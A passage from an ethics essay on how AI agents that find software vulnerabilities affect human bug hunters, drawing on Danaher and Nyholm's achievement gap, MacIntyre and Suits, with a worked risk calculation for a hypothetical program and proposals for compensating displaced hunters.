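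Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, apply similar ideas to automation. They begin with Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, who lost 4–1 to a computer program in 2016. He retired three years later, saying he could no longer be at the top even if he became the best human player. Danaher and Nyholm worry that automation will leave many workers in a similar position, which they call an achievement gap, with jobs but few chances to achieve anything in them.

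They judge an achievement by the value of the result, the person's part in producing it, what it cost her and whether she acted voluntarily. Assuming that the hunter chooses her own way of working, the other three factors might look like this:

| | Finds the flaw by hand | Confirms an agent's finding | Designs the search that an agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | A real flaw to fix | A real flaw to fix | A real flaw to fix |
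| Her part in it | Noticed the missing check | Showed that the agent was right | Decided where and how to look |
| Cost to her | Weeks of reading | Perhaps an hour | Perhaps days of design and testing |

The middle column is the achievement gap, where the software benefits just as much but the hunter has done less to bring that about. Danaher and Nyholm think people keep more of the achievement when they direct the machine, but not all of it. The designers of the program that beat Lee didn't work out its winning moves, and similarly, a hunter who designs a search doesn't find the flaw herself. Danaher and Nyholm also warn that only a few workers may get to direct the machines.

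The comparison of supporting roles to a musician's road crew is less convincing. A road crew's work matters less than the performance, but in security the people who check and repair flaws may contribute more than those who find them. In 2026, curl's team had plenty of reports but too few people to deal with them.

Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, points out that the thesis could mean either that automation removes some chances for achievement or that it leaves people with fewer overall. Ananda Dhakal's experience supports only the first, weaker claim, because new projects brought back some of the joy he had lost. Nobody knows how many other hunters could find similar projects.

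### What the loss costs other people

Strangers depend on the result of vulnerability research, whereas nobody is waiting at the summit for a climber who takes the slow route. If a bug hunter takes a month to find a flaw that an agent could find today, the program's users stay exposed in the meantime, and they never agreed to that for the sake of her satisfaction.

Suppose a person needs 30 days to find a flaw in Smallpix and an agent needs one. Each day, attackers have a 0.1% chance of finding it first, and if they do, they will harm 10,000 people. To keep the example simple, assume that a fix reaches everybody as soon as someone reports the flaw. Leaving the search to the person adds 29 days of exposure:

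chance that attackers find it in that time = 1 − 0.999²⁹ ≈ 2.86%

expected extra victims = 2.86% × 10,000 ≈ 286

If the attackers also have good agents, their daily chance might be 1% instead. The same delay would then cost about 2,500 expected victims.

Comparing 286 victims with one person's absorbing month is easier from the position of a single user, whose chance of harm rises by almost three percentage points. Few people would accept that extra risk so that a stranger could enjoy her work. The number of users doesn't change this, because someone who shares a program with nine others bears the same risk as someone who shares it with 9,999. But ten users, unlike ten thousand strangers, can discuss the risk and agree to it, perhaps because the hunter is a friend who maintains the program for free.

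A defender of hand work could reply that people often put others at risk for enjoyment. Someone who goes for a Sunday drive slightly endangers everyone else on the road, and most societies allow it, so enjoyment can justify some risk to others. But the risk from one drive is tiny, and drivers impose much the same risk on one another. The hunter's month adds a much larger risk, and Smallpix's users get nothing in return for it.

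The hunter doesn't wrong anyone just by reading code at her own pace. If she is a volunteer who otherwise wouldn't have looked at all, she makes users safer even if she takes 30 days to find the flaw. Whoever could have run the agent and chose not to is responsible for the delay. That is usually the software's maker, which can't set aside its duties to users just because a volunteer enjoys looking. The hunter becomes responsible too if she persuades the maker to hold its agents back, or if she already suspects a dangerous flaw and could have an agent check it by tomorrow but keeps the puzzle for herself.

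The philosophers who defend such work accept limits of this kind. Bradford says that obligations to others often give people stronger reasons than achievement does. Gheaus and Herzog deny that justice entitles anyone to a specific job. They also say that people have no claim to a job if they lack essential qualifications for it and their doing it would put others at risk. A skilled hunter has the qualifications, but a software maker that uses her instead of a much faster agent puts people at risk in a similar way.

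MacIntyre's theory also gives hunters their own reason not to keep agents away. He counts the excellence of what a practice produces among its internal goods. If hunters see protection as part of good work, a search that needlessly leaves people exposed fails by their own standards. The paper *Good Work*, which criticises Gheaus and Herzog for underrating concern for others, argues that most people want self-realisation at work only if they want part of their lives to be about other people's good. The hunters Akgul and colleagues surveyed ranked helping others well below enjoyment, so this won't persuade every hunter. But a hunter who cares only about the puzzle can find it in a contest, where nobody depends on the answer.

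### Is hunting more like chess or like riding to work?

Dhakal compared hunting for vulnerabilities by hand to riding a horse to work, not to playing chess, because a flaw is just as dangerous no matter who finds it. Whether he is right depends on what makes an activity a game.

The philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game offers a way to test the comparison. Suits (1973) held that every game has a goal, means of reaching it, rules, and players with a "lusory attitude", meaning that they accept the rules in order to make the game possible. In golf, the goal is to get a ball into a hole. Carrying it there would be easiest, but players accept rules against that because without them there would be no golf. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude” Essential for Playing* (2026) quotes his shorter definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt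 to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

By this definition, hunting by hand can be a game. The goal is to find a flaw, the rule is to use no agents, and the hunter accepts the rule because she wants to hunt that way. By contrast, a farmer in Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine, so he isn't playing a game. Neither is a hunter who works by hand because no company will give her access to its best model.

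Hunting differs from chess because its result matters outside the activity. Hurka argues that a game's goal is trivial in itself, so all the value lies in the process of reaching it. In golf, for example, nobody needs the ball to be in the hole. Smallpix's users do need somebody to find the missing length check, whether or not the hunter enjoys the work. Suits thought that adding needless obstacles was essential to games and irrational anywhere else.

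One way to test whether an activity needs human effort is to ask whether cheating would make the result worthless. A golfer who drops the ball into the hole by hand hasn't won at golf, because following the rules is part of winning. Secretly using an agent in a capture-the-flag contest for people likewise defeats the contest's purpose. If the Smallpix hunter breaks her own rule and secretly uses an agent, she spoils her game, but the program's users are just as safe, so human effort is optional for protecting them.

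The comparison with horses therefore needs a small correction. People still ride horses, but usually not when someone is waiting for them. A doctor who rides every weekend should still take the car when a patient has an emergency. Dhakal is right that searching for flaws in live software resembles the emergency, but hunting by hand still has value, as riding does.

Suits imagined a utopia where people can have whatever they need just by asking. One inhabitant builds houses by carpentry, although he could order them by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill. Hurka (2019) agrees that success at something difficult is worth caring about, but points out that we don't live in that utopia and have other important goals to pursue. If software had no attackers, we could leave all its flaws to the people who most enjoy finding them.

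### Working alongside an agent

The hunter in the 30-day example doesn't have to choose between her method and the users' safety, because the maker can run an agent while she reads the code by hand. If the agent finds the flaw on the first day, the calculation no longer includes the 286 expected victims, and she can still spend the month reading.

But she may no longer feel needed. If she finds the flaw on day 30, she has still done something difficult and done it well, so Bradford would still call it an achievement. Her skill has probably grown too. But she has lost the contribution to society, which depends more on other people's needs than the other goods in Gheaus and Herzog's list do.

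The maker should not try to preserve the feeling by fixing the flaw without telling the hunter. Robert Nozick's experience machine is an imaginary device that gives people the feeling of any life they choose, such as one in which they cure cancer. Hurka argues that life in the machine is bad partly because its users never achieve their goals. A hunter who thinks she has protected 10,000 people, when the agent did it a month ago, is in a milder version of the same situation. If she knows the flaw is already fixed and wants to look for it anyway, she is not being deceived, and there is no problem.

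The hunter may also still be needed. The example assumes that the agent always finds the flaw, but real agents sometimes miss one. Suppose the agent has a one in five chance of missing this flaw, and that no other defender would find it that year. If only the agent looks, the expected number of victims between the second day and the end of the year is about 610. If the hunter looks too, and finds on day 30 whatever the agent missed, the number falls to about 57. Her search spares more than 550 people on average, nearly twice as many as the agent saved in the original example.

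This depends on her finding what the agent misses. She is more likely to do so if she searches differently, perhaps by starting from what the owner meant the program to do, and much less likely if she reads the same files in the same order. Her contribution will also shrink if agents improve, and it would then be flattery to tell her that she is essential to the program's security.

If Smallpix has a queue of confirmed flaws and she is one of the few people who can repair them, those flaws also stay open while she spends a month reading code, even though the agent runs in the background. An employer can reasonably ask her to work on the queue instead. A volunteer's free time is her own, and spending it reading code does no more harm than spending it reading a novel.

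### Where the value of the work can decide

Contests are the clearest case, because nobody relies on the targets, so excluding agents makes no user less safe. Some argue that AI belongs in contests because it is useful in security research, but the kabir.au essay rejects this on the grounds that contests were never meant to be research. The essay describes the loss of, among other things, the feeling that "a clever human solved something difficult because they understood it deeply". This is an internal good in MacIntyre's sense, and in a contest it is a sufficient reason to leave the work to people. Organisers may still have trouble enforcing a ban on agents, but that is a separate problem from whether they should want one.

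Teaching is similar. *Missing the point?* (2026), a post on a University of Edinburgh blog, applies MacIntyre's ideas to students who use generative AI uncritically. They may still get the qualification and the job, but they miss the intellectual formation the course was supposed to give them. The post accepts that many students come to university mainly for a job and that universities can't ignore this, but argues that universities should better explain what else a subject offers.

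MacIntyre claims that people can recognise a practice's internal goods only by taking part in it. If he is right, a student who has always handed puzzles to an agent can't know what she is missing. That is another reason to teach hunting by hand, even if supervising agents turns out not to require it. A course could have everyone find a few flaws unaided and then let them decide whether to continue. Some will find it tedious, but they will have tried it before deciding.

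Hobby hunters can keep the pleasure of the work without putting the public at risk if they choose their targets carefully. Once most users of Smallpix have installed a fix, a hunter who avoids reading about it can search the old version for a real flaw. Bradford notes that people bake bread and brew beer at home when they could easily buy better, which suggests that they value the difficulty. If the hunter finds a flaw that agents missed and that still affects current versions, she has to report it like anybody else.

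The value of the work can also be a reason to choose between two equally safe arrangements. Suppose a bounty programme wants to give people a week's head start before it lets agents search a new version. With the numbers from the earlier example, a week of delay after release adds about 70 expected victims. If the head start comes before release, nobody is running the new version yet, so its flaws can't hurt anyone. This delays the release, which is acceptable unless the new version contains urgent fixes, and those can go out separately.

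Teams can apply the same reasoning to how they divide work between people and agents. Suppose a browser maker is choosing between two plans. In the first, agents choose every target and researchers only check the results. In the second, the researchers choose half the targets and take turns checking. If both plans find the same flaws equally soon, the company should prefer the second. If the second plan costs $20,000 a year more in computing and wages, the company can reasonably pay, because the money is its own. If it delays reports by a week, users are less safe, and the researchers' satisfaction isn't a good enough reason for that.

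Danaher and Nyholm suggest several ways to keep jobs meaningful after automation, but not all suit security. In one, machines build furniture and workers add carvings of their own design, which customers might pay extra for. No user of Smallpix would pay more because somebody found a flaw by hand. Danaher and Nyholm also caution that "work is not charity", so an employer can't invent tasks merely to keep people involved. Giving researchers more freedom over their remaining tasks is more promising, especially as they disagree about which tasks are dull. Dhakal misses the digging that others are happy to hand over, and a team that asks its members what they like can often accommodate both preferences without making anyone worse off.

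### What do the people who gain owe to those who lose?

Automated hunting gives users safer software, software makers cheaper searches, and AI companies paying customers. Hunters bear some of the losses, even when automation is the right decision. They may still be owed something, just as a community that rightly closes a dangerous factory may owe something to the people who worked there.

AI companies have a particular reason to support the bug-hunting community. In Ptacek's account, models are good at finding flaws partly because they learned every published class of bug, and hunters wrote much of that material for free. The kabir.au essay complains that companies now sell AI products back to the community whose work made the training data valuable. Hunters published their work for anyone to learn from, so it isn't obvious that the companies took anything that belonged to the hunters. But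 a company that has profited from a community's generosity has a good reason to pay for its contests and teaching, and to help independent researchers qualify for the company's stronger models.

Gheaus and Herzog propose broader measures for people who can't find the goods of work in their jobs. Governments could pay for retraining in some cases, or change the rules so that people can earn a living in fewer hours. A basic income, paid regularly to everybody whether or not they work, would let people look for those goods outside paid work. Gheaus and Herzog don't commit to it, because it might have other drawbacks. A basic income would suit a vulnerability hunter displaced by AI agents unusually well, since she could keep reading code by hand without needing to be the first to report a flaw.

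These measures matter most to people who can't easily change jobs, for example because they are old, ill or tied to one place. Most bounty hunters in the survey by Akgul and colleagues were young and earned only a side income from bounties, so many other displaced workers have a stronger claim on public money. A 50-year-old penetration tester with a family and a mortgage has a stronger claim than a student who used to win a few bounties a year. Her employer saves money by replacing her, so it owes her more than the public does, including early warning and time to retrain.

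Gheaus and Herzog chose their four goods partly because money can't buy them, so hunters will need other worthwhile work as well as money. Software makers could use part of their savings to pay former hunters to check reports and repair flaws, which projects like curl badly need. Danaher and Nyholm warn that friendly colleagues and extra freedom will feel empty if a person's job contributes little to the result. Repair work contributes a lot, so it could restore a hunter's sense of being needed, even if she never enjoys it as much as hunting.
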